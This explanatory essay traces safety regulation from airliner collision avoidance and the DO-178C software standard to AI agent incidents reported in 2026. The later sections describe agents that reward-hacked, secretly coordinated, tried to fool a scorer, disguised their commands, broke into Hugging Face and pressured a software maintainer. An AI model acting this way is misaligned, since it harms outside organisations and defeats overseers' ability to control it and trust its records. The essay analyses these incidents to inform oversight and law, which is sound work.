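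Early collision-warning designs gave too many false alarms near busy airports or worked only if both aircraft carried the same equipment. In 1981 the FAA settled on a design that used the radio transponders most aircraft already had. That design, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. In August 1986 a small private plane struck an Aeroméxico jet over Cerritos, California, and 82 people died, 15 of them on the ground. In December 1987 Congress ordered airlines to install TCAS on aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats, and it later extended the deadline to the end of 1993.

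American airlines then went about three decades without a fatal midair collision. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The jet was at about 300 feet, and TCAS does not tell pilots to climb or descend within about 1,000 feet of the ground, where a descent would be dangerous.

### A software standard that is not a law

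By the 1980s airliners relied on software for navigation and engine control, and eventually for flight control. American rules for large aircraft require that any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at roughly one in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer has to show that its systems meet this requirement, but the rules did not, and still do not, tell it how to write the software.

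Most manufacturers do this for software by following DO-178C. RTCA, a private American standards body, writes it jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which publishes the same text as ED-12C. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, gives its history. RTCA published the original in 1982, a revision in 1985 and a complete rewrite, DO-178B, in December 1992. The joint committee that produced DO-178C began meeting in March 2005 and finished in November 2011, and was told to stay compatible with DO-178B where it could. Regulators formally recognised DO-178C in 2013.

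Regulators adopted the software standard DO-178 without making it law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular, describes the standard as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the regulations. A manufacturer that chooses this route has to follow the circular in full, and one that prefers another method has to persuade the regulator to accept it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own version, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). Under it, an alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA has to approve it for each product.

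In practice, manufacturers have little choice but to use DO-178. Its paperwork is familiar and auditors have seen it many times, whereas a novel method might delay an aircraft worth billions of dollars. This arrangement is easier to update than a boiler law that names one edition of a code, because the FAA can recognise a new version by replacing its circular. Even so, the committee took almost seven years to produce a modest revision.

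Existing software does not have to move to each new version of DO-178. A company with approved DO-178B processes can use them on new projects if the processes have no known deficiencies and have already produced software of at least the same criticality for a certified product. The FAA also provides a table for translating older ratings. Software approved at Level 2 under the 1985 version can be used where today's rules call for Level B, but not Level A.

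### From severity to software level

The manufacturer's safety engineers start by listing the ways each aircraft function could fail and how each failure would affect the people on board. The severity of those effects sets the software level, which determines how many of the standard's objectives the developer must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a software fault | Objectives | Of these, checked independently | Code coverage |
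|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants, or a crew close to overload | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

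Each objective is something the developer must show with documents, such as that the requirements are accurate and consistent, or that the team controls changes to the code. "Independently" means that someone other than the author does the checking, though that person can work for the same company.

Most of the work is keeping each stage of development consistent with the one before. Engineers break the aircraft's system requirements down into high-level software requirements, then into low-level ones detailed enough to program from, then into source code and the object code that the computer runs. At Level C and above, reviewers check every step. At Level D, they check that the high-level requirements match the system requirements and that the finished program meets them, but they can skip the steps between. The regulator doesn't count the source code as part of the approved design at Level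 D.

The regulator's auditors, or company employees it has authorised, usually review the plans, the development, the testing and the final package in turn. If safety engineers mistakenly rate a dangerous function "minor" early on, it gets only Level D scrutiny, which undermines all of these reviews.

### Four tests out of eight

The table's last column concerns gaps in testing. Developers write tests from the requirements, so code could go unexamined if no requirement calls for it or the tests happen to miss it. At the higher levels, developers must measure how much of the code the tests exercised. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires them to show that each condition in a logical decision can change the outcome by itself.

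Suppose an alarm should sound if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is near the ground, or if the pilot presses a test button. Call these conditions A, B and C. The programmer writes:

(A and B) or C

Each condition can be true (T) or false (F), so there are eight combinations. MC/DC needs only four of them:

| Test | A: gear up | B: near ground | C: button pressed | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
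| TTF | true | true | false | sounds |
| FTF | false | true | false | silent |
| TFF | true | false | false | silent |
| TFT | true | false | true | sounds |

Between TTF and FTF only A changes, and the alarm stops, so A affects the result. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C.

The weaker measures let more errors through. TTF alone may run every statement, which is enough for Level C. Level B requires the decision to come out both ways, which TTF and TFF achieve. But a program that looked only at height would pass those two tests. It would fail under MC/DC, which includes FTF, because it would wrongly sound the alarm in that case.

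MC/DC can miss errors too. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "A and (B or C)". The test button then does nothing when the gear is down, yet the program gives the right answer in all four tests. Replacing TFT with FTT exposes the mistake, and the new set still satisfies MC/DC because FTF and FTT differ only in C. A test written from the requirement that the button must always work would also expose it. The committee expects developers to find errors with tests written from requirements, and to use coverage to find what those tests did not exercise. Holloway remarks in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that anybody who talks about "MC/DC testing" is speaking loosely or doesn't know what they are talking about.

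For a decision with n conditions, MC/DC takes at least n + 1 tests in general, and testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) counted the conditions in Level A software from five avionics units in 1995. About 81% of the roughly 20,000 logical expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations of 36 independent inputs would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC could take as few as 37 tests.

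The committee adopted the measure in 1992 as a compromise. Its members wanted to explore the logic of Level A software completely but accepted that this was impractical, so they borrowed a method that three aircraft programmes had adapted from hardware testing. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, describes an industry survey in which many developers called the measure difficult to meet and its cost exorbitant.

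The number of tests also depends on how the programmer structures the code. A decision such as "(B or C) and D" needs four tests when written as one statement. Hayhurst and colleagues show that if the programmer splits it into two shorter statements, three tests can satisfy MC/DC for both, although the logic hasn't changed.

### Why regulators don't simply test it

Running the software until everybody is confident would be a more direct approach than auditing paperwork, but the numbers rule it out. If software fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester has to run it for so long that software failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of surviving:

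e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For one failure per billion hours, t is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same rule. After any failure, the test would have to start again with corrected software. Even a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years, and the manufacturer would need the result before carrying any passengers.

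The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that test conditions match those in service. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must follow exactly the same distribution as the test inputs. They describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, had looked for a way around these numbers in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. They then examined two popular shortcuts.

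One was to find and fix bugs, plot how quickly the failure rate fell, and extrapolate. In one experimental program the failure rate dropped from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as the testers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last would by itself take about 340,000 years. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

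The second shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions fail independently, and each fails once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But people make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran a million test cases through 27 separately written versions of one program, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli showed that measuring the rate of rare joint failures takes as long as testing the finished system.

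DO-178C requires a disciplined development process and independent review in place of a measured failure rate. The process should produce fewer errors, and the review should catch more of those that remain, but nobody can convert either expectation into a failure rate, and the committee did not try. The regulator accepts Level A software in systems that must fail less than once in a billion hours, but completing the Level A objectives does not establish that the software meets that rate.

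### What the safety record supports

Butler and Finelli warned that without major changes in method, disasters would almost certainly become more frequent as computers took over life-critical jobs. That didn't happen in commercial aviation. Holloway, who worked at the same NASA centre, reported that by 2012, some twenty years after DO-178B appeared, investigators had not attributed any fatal airline accident to a software error. He added that many of the devices that made flying safer, including the improved terrain warning, depended heavily on software.

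This record is strong evidence that the industry as a whole was doing something right, but weaker evidence for DO-178 in particular. Nearly every airliner maker followed the standard, so there is no comparison group like the houses outside California's wildfire code in Baylis and Boomhower's study. Backup computers, trained pilots and regulators' power to order repairs to a whole fleet after a minor incident may also explain part of the record. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, wrote in a set of slides, "We don't really know why DO-178B worked". Rushby (2016) was concerned that aviation was changing quickly, with more autonomy and unmanned aircraft, and that nobody could predict whether the standard would keep working without knowing why it had worked before.

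Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence through explicit steps. Evidence was easy to find in the standard, but reasons often weren't. The committee had described its Level C requirement to run every statement as "deemed satisfactory", without saying why that was enough. Holloway and Graydon found that committee members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less on the reasons, and least of all on why an objective applied at one level and not another. A committee can evidently write a useful code without agreeing on the reasons for its requirements, but such a code gives little help to an assessor who has to judge an unusual case.

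Their reconstruction also exposed the assumption on which the standard rests. The objectives establish that software correctly implements its requirements, but concluding that the software is safe means assuming that those requirements include everything safety demands. Other engineers, following other documents, decide what safety demands. They warned that a developer who follows the guidance may end up correctly implementing bad requirements.

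### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX around larger engines mounted further forward than on earlier 737s. In some steep manoeuvres, the engines made the nose rise more easily than pilots and regulators expected. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air grew too large.

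MCAS took the angle of attack from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In the original design it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for each activation. If the pilot countered with the trim switches and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again a few seconds later.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew countered its nose-down commands more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157.

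Investigators did not find that the MCAS code departed from its specification. When a sensor reading indicated that the angle of attack was too high, the code moved the tail, as its designers had specified. Testers could have met every Level A objective, including MC/DC, and confirmed that this dangerous behaviour matched the specification.

The error came earlier, in the safety assessment. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a severity that on its own calls for Level C, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a bad sensor would also set off. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had to diagnose the fault amid warnings about speed and altitude, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

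The FAA might have caught this, but it had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees authorised to act for it, and some FAA specialists did not know how powerful MCAS had become. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on pilot training. Congress had already passed a law in December 2020 that tightened supervision of employees acting for the FAA and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems like MCAS. The aircraft returned to service in the United States after twenty months. The revised software compares both sensors, acts only once for each event and never pushes harder than a pilot can resist with the control column.

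DO-178's good record survives the MAX crashes if a software error means only code that fails to meet its specification. But code that meets a faulty specification can still endanger passengers, and there had been earlier signs of this weakness. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than a hundred people. One of its data units had sent false spikes in the angle-of-attack reading, and the flight computers' logic had not allowed for two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Rushby noted in 2016, before either MAX crash, that several failures had come from faulty software requirements.

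The FAA has since explored an optional alternative to DO-178C as a basis for approval, partly with Holloway's help. Developers would argue that their software has three "overarching properties": the requirements capture what the aircraft needs, the software meets them, and anything extra in the software does no harm. The first property addresses the kind of failure seen in MCAS, though somebody would still have to judge whether the requirements were right.

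### Components that learn from data

DO-178C relies on tracing software to detailed requirements, which doesn't work for a neural network. Engineers set the network's size and training method, but a training program adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network performs well on examples. Reviewers can't trace any one weight to a requirement. They can state what the whole network should do, such as find the runway in a camera image, but they can't break that down into steps detailed enough to program from.

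Structural coverage also becomes meaningless. The code of a simple network mostly repeats one operation, which multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The last step contains a single yes-or-no condition, and almost any image will make it true in some parts of the network and false in others. A developer could therefore come close to full MC/DC with one image, whether or not the network could recognize runways.

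Testing works a little better here than it does for a target of one failure per billion hours, but still not well enough. By Ladkin and Littlewood's rule, if a network correctly handles 30,000 independent test images, we can claim with 95% confidence that it makes fewer than one error in 10,000 images. At one image a second, a network with that error rate would make a mistake about every three hours. The claim also holds only if the test images match what the camera will see in service, including fog, snow and dirt on the lens.

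In 2019, SAE International, an engineering society that writes aerospace standards, began working on machine learning with EUROCAE. SAE's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's working group WG-114, which meet jointly, published a statement of concerns in 2021 that identified where machine learning didn't fit existing standards. Their main project is a process standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It focuses on models that developers train in advance and then freeze, so the aircraft flies with the same network that reviewers examined. The standard was still a draft in mid-2025, by which time it had taken about as long as DO-178C.

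EASA's guidance sorts AI applications by autonomy into tools that assist a pilot, systems that share decisions with one, and systems that act largely alone. The second edition, published in March 2024, covers the first two groups. Developers have to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that their training and test data represent those conditions, and verify both the trained model and the version installed on the aircraft. This resembles DO-178C, except that much of the checking moves from the code to the data. In November 2025 EASA opened its first formal proposal for specifications on trustworthy AI to public comment. The FAA's 2024 roadmap is more cautious and recommends starting with uses whose failure would do little harm and learning from them before going further.

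In the meantime, a manufacturer can surround a network with ordinary software. A simple monitor, which developers can verify under DO-178C, checks the network's output and switches control to a conventional backup if the aircraft approaches a limit. ASTM published a standard for this design in 2017, initially for drones. The design works where engineers can define a safe limit from which the backup can always recover. A monitor can keep the aircraft from descending too low, but to detect that the network had chosen the wrong runway, it would have to find the right one itself.

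Some neural networks are small enough that properties of their behavior can be proved mathematically. Engineers working on a collision-avoidance system for drones, a relative of TCAS, wanted to replace an advice table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford wrote a program that could prove properties of these networks over a whole range of inputs, for example that a network would never advise a sharp turn when a slower aircraft was far away. It proved several properties and found inputs that violated others. Each network had only 300 neurons in its hidden layers, and some proofs took days. The team also had to decide which properties a safe network should have.

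## Do safety rules need visible failures, and has AI had them?

Most of the safety laws described so far followed a disaster, and the failures that led legislators to act tended to have four properties. People outside the responsible firm could see them, and someone could attribute them to a cause. They happened repeatedly, so owners couldn't dismiss each one as a freak accident. They also left society intact and able to write a rule in response.

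Steamboat explosions were visible before their causes were widely understood. When the Moselle blew up near Cincinnati in 1838, few people knew why boilers exploded, and the law Congress passed that year gave inspectors nothing definite to check. By 1852, the Franklin Institute's findings had reached the public, and boats on the western rivers had suffered about a hundred more explosions. Congress could then require a test for weak boilers.

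A failure can have all four properties and still not lead to a law. House fires kill people every year from well-understood causes, yet most American states have refused to require home sprinklers. Boilers on farms and in sawmills exploded for decades while their owners blocked inspection bills.

### How long known practices waited

The table shows how long each practice had been in use or described in writing before a law required it. The starting dates are rough, and a stricter definition of "known" would make them later.

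| Practice | Known by | Required by law | Wait | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brick outer walls in London | 1605 | 1667 | 62 years | Great Fire |
| Pressure tests for steamboat boilers | 1817 | 1852 | 35 years | Henry Clay fire |
| Construction rules for land boilers, Massachusetts | 1898 | 1908 | 10 years | Brockton and Lynn explosions |
| ASME boiler code, South Carolina | 1915 | 2005 | 90 years | Columbia explosion |
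| Sprinklers in New York factories | 1880s | 1912 | About 30 years | Triangle fire |
| Earthquake design for California schools | 1927 | 1933 | 6 years | Long Beach earthquake |
| Collision alarms in airliners | 1981 | 1987 | 6 years | Cerritos collision |
| Aviation software standard DO-178C | 2011 | 2013, as an accepted method | 2 years | No fatal software accident |

The disaster didn't always match the remedy. The Henry Clay burned, and Congress used the occasion to deal with exploding boilers as well.

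Two cases suggest that safety rules can come before a disaster. France restricted high-pressure boilers in 1823, before one had caused an accident there, and aviation regulators accepted software standards without waiting for faulty code to bring down an airliner. But French officials had read about explosions abroad, and the country had only about two hundred steam engines, so there were few owners to object. In aviation, the FAA could already refuse to certify an aircraft, and Congress had created it two years after the Grand Canyon collision of 1956. So an agency that can refuse approval can act before a disaster, though it may take an earlier disaster to create the agency.

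### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented AI failure so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks for AI agents, which are models that can run programs and act on their own. In each task, the agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and ran the models in sandboxes, environments meant to be cut off from the internet.

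Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

The trouble had started during training in May, when agents whose tasks depended on files they couldn't reach began leaving notes for each other on a shared server that supplied their software. By 26 May some had used the server to get onto the internet, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity knocked the server out. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident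 response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating.

The next day, agents found another way to leave messages. OpenAI later invited two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

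Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym, and they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and disqualify them. They spent days trying to fool this check, which METR understands OpenAI had not switched on. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

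Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of source code. They did this using login credentials that other people had left exposed online and flaws in the company's software. The investigators read the agents' chains of thought, the running notes a model writes as it works. The most common reason in these notes for joining in was to learn more about the scorer.

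They also tried to alter the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. These were small trials that were easy to notice. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the scorer. He estimates that roughly 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public.

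Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July, matched its evidence with Hugging Face's the next day, and announced on 21 July that its models had done it. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

### The other incidents of 2026

Other developers soon reported break-ins by their own models, which the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists by date. On 30 July Anthropic said that a search of more than 141,000 test runs had found three in which its models broke into real organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked. The security start-up Irregular was running the tests in the Meta and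 Google cases.

In a test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. After its early attempts failed, the model created fake identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. Anthropic said the model was "very difficult to shift" from the attack, even after the company told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people.

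One Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that another was practising on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, which nobody processed.

OpenAI also delayed a model release, though no law required it to. On 28 September it said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at completing tasks, because its researchers were worried about the model's unauthorised behaviour.

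### Alignment or test set-up?

California's attorney general blames the test set-up. His office sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" without proper oversight. A plaintiff would naturally argue this, since it is easier to hold a company responsible for poor testing than for a model's unexpected behaviour, but there is also good evidence for it. OpenAI had removed safeguards, unintentionally set impossible tasks, and carried on after an alarm.

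OpenAI's report treats the incident as a failure of alignment too, and details of the training support that. Developers train agents partly by rewarding success, and an agent can earn the reward in a way the developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into where the original was stored, copied it, and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The agents' notes show that many recognised the attack on Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

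A better sandbox would have kept the agents in, but it wouldn't have changed what they tried to do, so they were not aligned. The Anthropic and Meta break-ins are harder to classify. Testers had given Anthropic's models a fictional scenario and told them to break into a machine, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration that left its model with internet access. A model that mistakes a real computer for part of the game is making a different error from Mythos 5, which persisted after somebody had explained that the people were real.

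When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the bare test conditions brought out much of the behaviour, though not all of it. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have done so. This estimate is rough, because the agents recruited one another and a smaller group might never have started the attack.

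The answer affects what a law should require. A rule about sandboxes would require network isolation, alarms and a working off switch, which ordinary security engineers know how to check. A rule about alignment would have to cover training, for which there is no agreed test yet.

### Who could tell what had happened?

Hugging Face could see the damage, but the cause was visible mostly to OpenAI. Hugging Face could reconstruct some 17,600 actions inside and around its systems, and its investigators inferred that the agent was looking for benchmark solutions. OpenAI also describes agents looking for the answers online. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and concluded that most of the agents were after the scorer. A remedy that only hid the answers better would not have stopped agents that could already generate them.

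The two groups saw those transcripts because OpenAI let them. They spent six days on its premises, took no payment apart from free use of its models, and could publish no more than thirty extracts of raw reasoning. OpenAI could remove anything non-public, though METR says a note marks any redaction important to the conclusions. The agreed scope excluded safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. After the Brockton explosion, five experts could discuss the boiler's seam at a public inquest. Outsiders studying AI incidents are in a position closer to that of the Treasury's investigators in 1830, whom steamboat owners refused to help.

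People without access have struggled to establish even basic facts. Transluce, a research lab, found signs that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website but couldn't confidently link them to OpenAI. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers about the July attack, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as "released", though it was an internal prototype. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made 27 such incidents public, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested those claims, and losing control of an agent doesn't mean it hacked anybody.

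The AI record has some of the four properties. There have been many incidents, at several companies, and society has come through them easily. Nobody in these accounts died, so the pressure for a law is weaker than it was after the Moselle explosion or the Triangle fire. Outsiders can see some of the failures but can seldom establish the cause without the developer's help.

### How officials responded

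Two days after OpenAI's announcement, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) connects the bill directly to the attack. In September a Democrat and a Republican proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, and his subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September.

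Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the hearing. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) quotes Hawley's summary of his preferred rule, "if you break it, you pay for it". The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

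In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). California sued OpenAI in November. OpenAI told NPR that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major lab had found (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

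Two days after the lawsuit, Governor Gavin Newsom published proposals for independent testing, state safety standards and the power to order an emergency shutdown. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) links the proposals to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments. On 3 December, the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

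Most of this deals with containing a model, shutting it down, reporting what it did or paying for the damage. Hardly any of it deals with how developers train models, although OpenAI traced much of the July behaviour to training. Congress made a similar choice in 1838, when it set penalties for explosions it couldn't yet explain. This is reasonable for now, because containment works to some extent on any model, whatever made it misbehave. But a containment rule doesn't require developers to align their models, and legislators who pass one may feel they have dealt with the problem.

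### A failure with no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *AGI Ruin* for MIRI, argues in five steps that learning from disasters will not work for advanced AI.

1. Some future AI system will be capable enough to kill everybody if it is not aligned.
2. Nobody can correct that mistake afterwards.
3. The alignment technique therefore has to work on what he calls the first critical try, the first time anybody runs a system that capable.
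4. Experiments on weaker systems can't show that it will work, because the conditions change. A weak system that turns on its makers gets caught, whereas a strong one might succeed, or might behave well until it could.
5. Developers can't put off the attempt until they are certain, because a less careful one will go ahead.

If the argument is right, the decisive AI failure would not be survivable, so a legislature that waits for it will never get to act. The boiler code would also be a poor model, because inspectors and engineers learned from hundreds of explosions that each destroyed one boat or one factory.

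People dispute several of the steps. Some researchers doubt that a misaligned system could kill everybody, or think other AI systems would help stop it. The fifth step depends on politics, since governments could in principle agree to hold every developer back. For how laws get made, the most important questions are whether the fourth step holds and how much people can learn from systems too weak to be fatal.

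Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long debated Yudkowsky, replied in 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that there is only one critical try, but argues that researchers can learn a good deal before it by studying smaller failures, building toy versions of the problem and seeing which techniques work, as in other sciences. He concedes that nothing forces anybody to solve the problem before building the dangerous system. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but adds much less to the difficulty of the scientific one.

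The events of 2026 give this reply some support. The agents' behaviour was crude enough for people to find, and it happened in systems that couldn't do irreversible harm. Researchers learned specific lessons about impossible tasks, rewarding the wrong behaviour and what happens when agents can talk to each other. Detection also improved. In July, the alert that exposed the agents came eleven days after they reached the internet. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped its sandbox, and California's complaint says the company detected it within minutes.

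The same events also show that developers can fail to learn from less serious failures. Between May and early July, OpenAI saw agents use the internet without permission, saw an alarm, and saw that agents had taken over a server. It resumed testing the day before the agents got out again. In the September case, according to the complaint, the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

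A more basic difficulty is that small failures may become harder to see as models improve. The agents in July worked hard to disguise their transcripts from an automated scorer. More capable agents that wanted to get past human reviewers might leave much less evidence. A developer could also make this worse by training away the signs that monitors look for without removing the tendency behind them. If so, a long period without visible failures could mean either that the technique works or that the failures are hidden.

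Engineers solved a version of this problem for boilers with the hydrostatic test, which makes a weak boiler leak instead of explode. The closest equivalent AI developers have is a sandbox, where a model can fail harmlessly under demanding conditions. In July, both the sandbox and the models inside it failed. Even a perfect sandbox would not expose a model that behaves well because it recognises the test.

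### Making failures visible by reporting them

If the decisive failure may come too late to learn from, the lessons have to come from smaller ones, and somebody outside the company needs to hear about them. The aviation industry learned this from the crash of TWA Flight 514. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same high ground on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

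The FAA then set up a national system for reporting near-misses and had NASA run it, because NASA has no power to punish pilots. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

AI reporting rules are at an earlier stage. California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, makes developers report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the July attack qualifies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House's draft framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models, the kind OpenAI was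 testing.

In October three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary guidance that fills part of the gap. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Hoefer points out that this definition includes cases that affect nobody outside the company and excludes cases where an attacker tricked the model into misbehaving. The guidance also defines a control near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

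By that definition, OpenAI had reportable events weeks before Hugging Face did. If a legal duty to report had begun with the alarm of 27 June, California's 15-day limit would have made the report due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Newsom's panel wants to cut the limit to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report would then have been due on 29 June. The earlier deadline would have helped only if OpenAI had recognised the alarm as an incident and whoever received the report had the knowledge and power to intervene.

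Unsettled definitions can delay such rules for years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Reporting deadlines also don't help with incidents a company hasn't noticed. Anthropic's model sent its false murder tip in July, the company found it in late September, and the police heard in early October.

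Incident reports also need to say how many runs the incidents came from. Anthropic's three break-ins in 141,000 test runs are a rate of about one in 47,000, but many of those runs may have had no route to the internet, so the rate among the runs that did could be much higher. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control comes with no total. Historians could judge the 1852 steamboat law only because Denault had estimated how many miles people travelled. Without a similar measure of AI use, a rising count could mean that models are getting worse, that companies are running more of them, or that people are looking harder.

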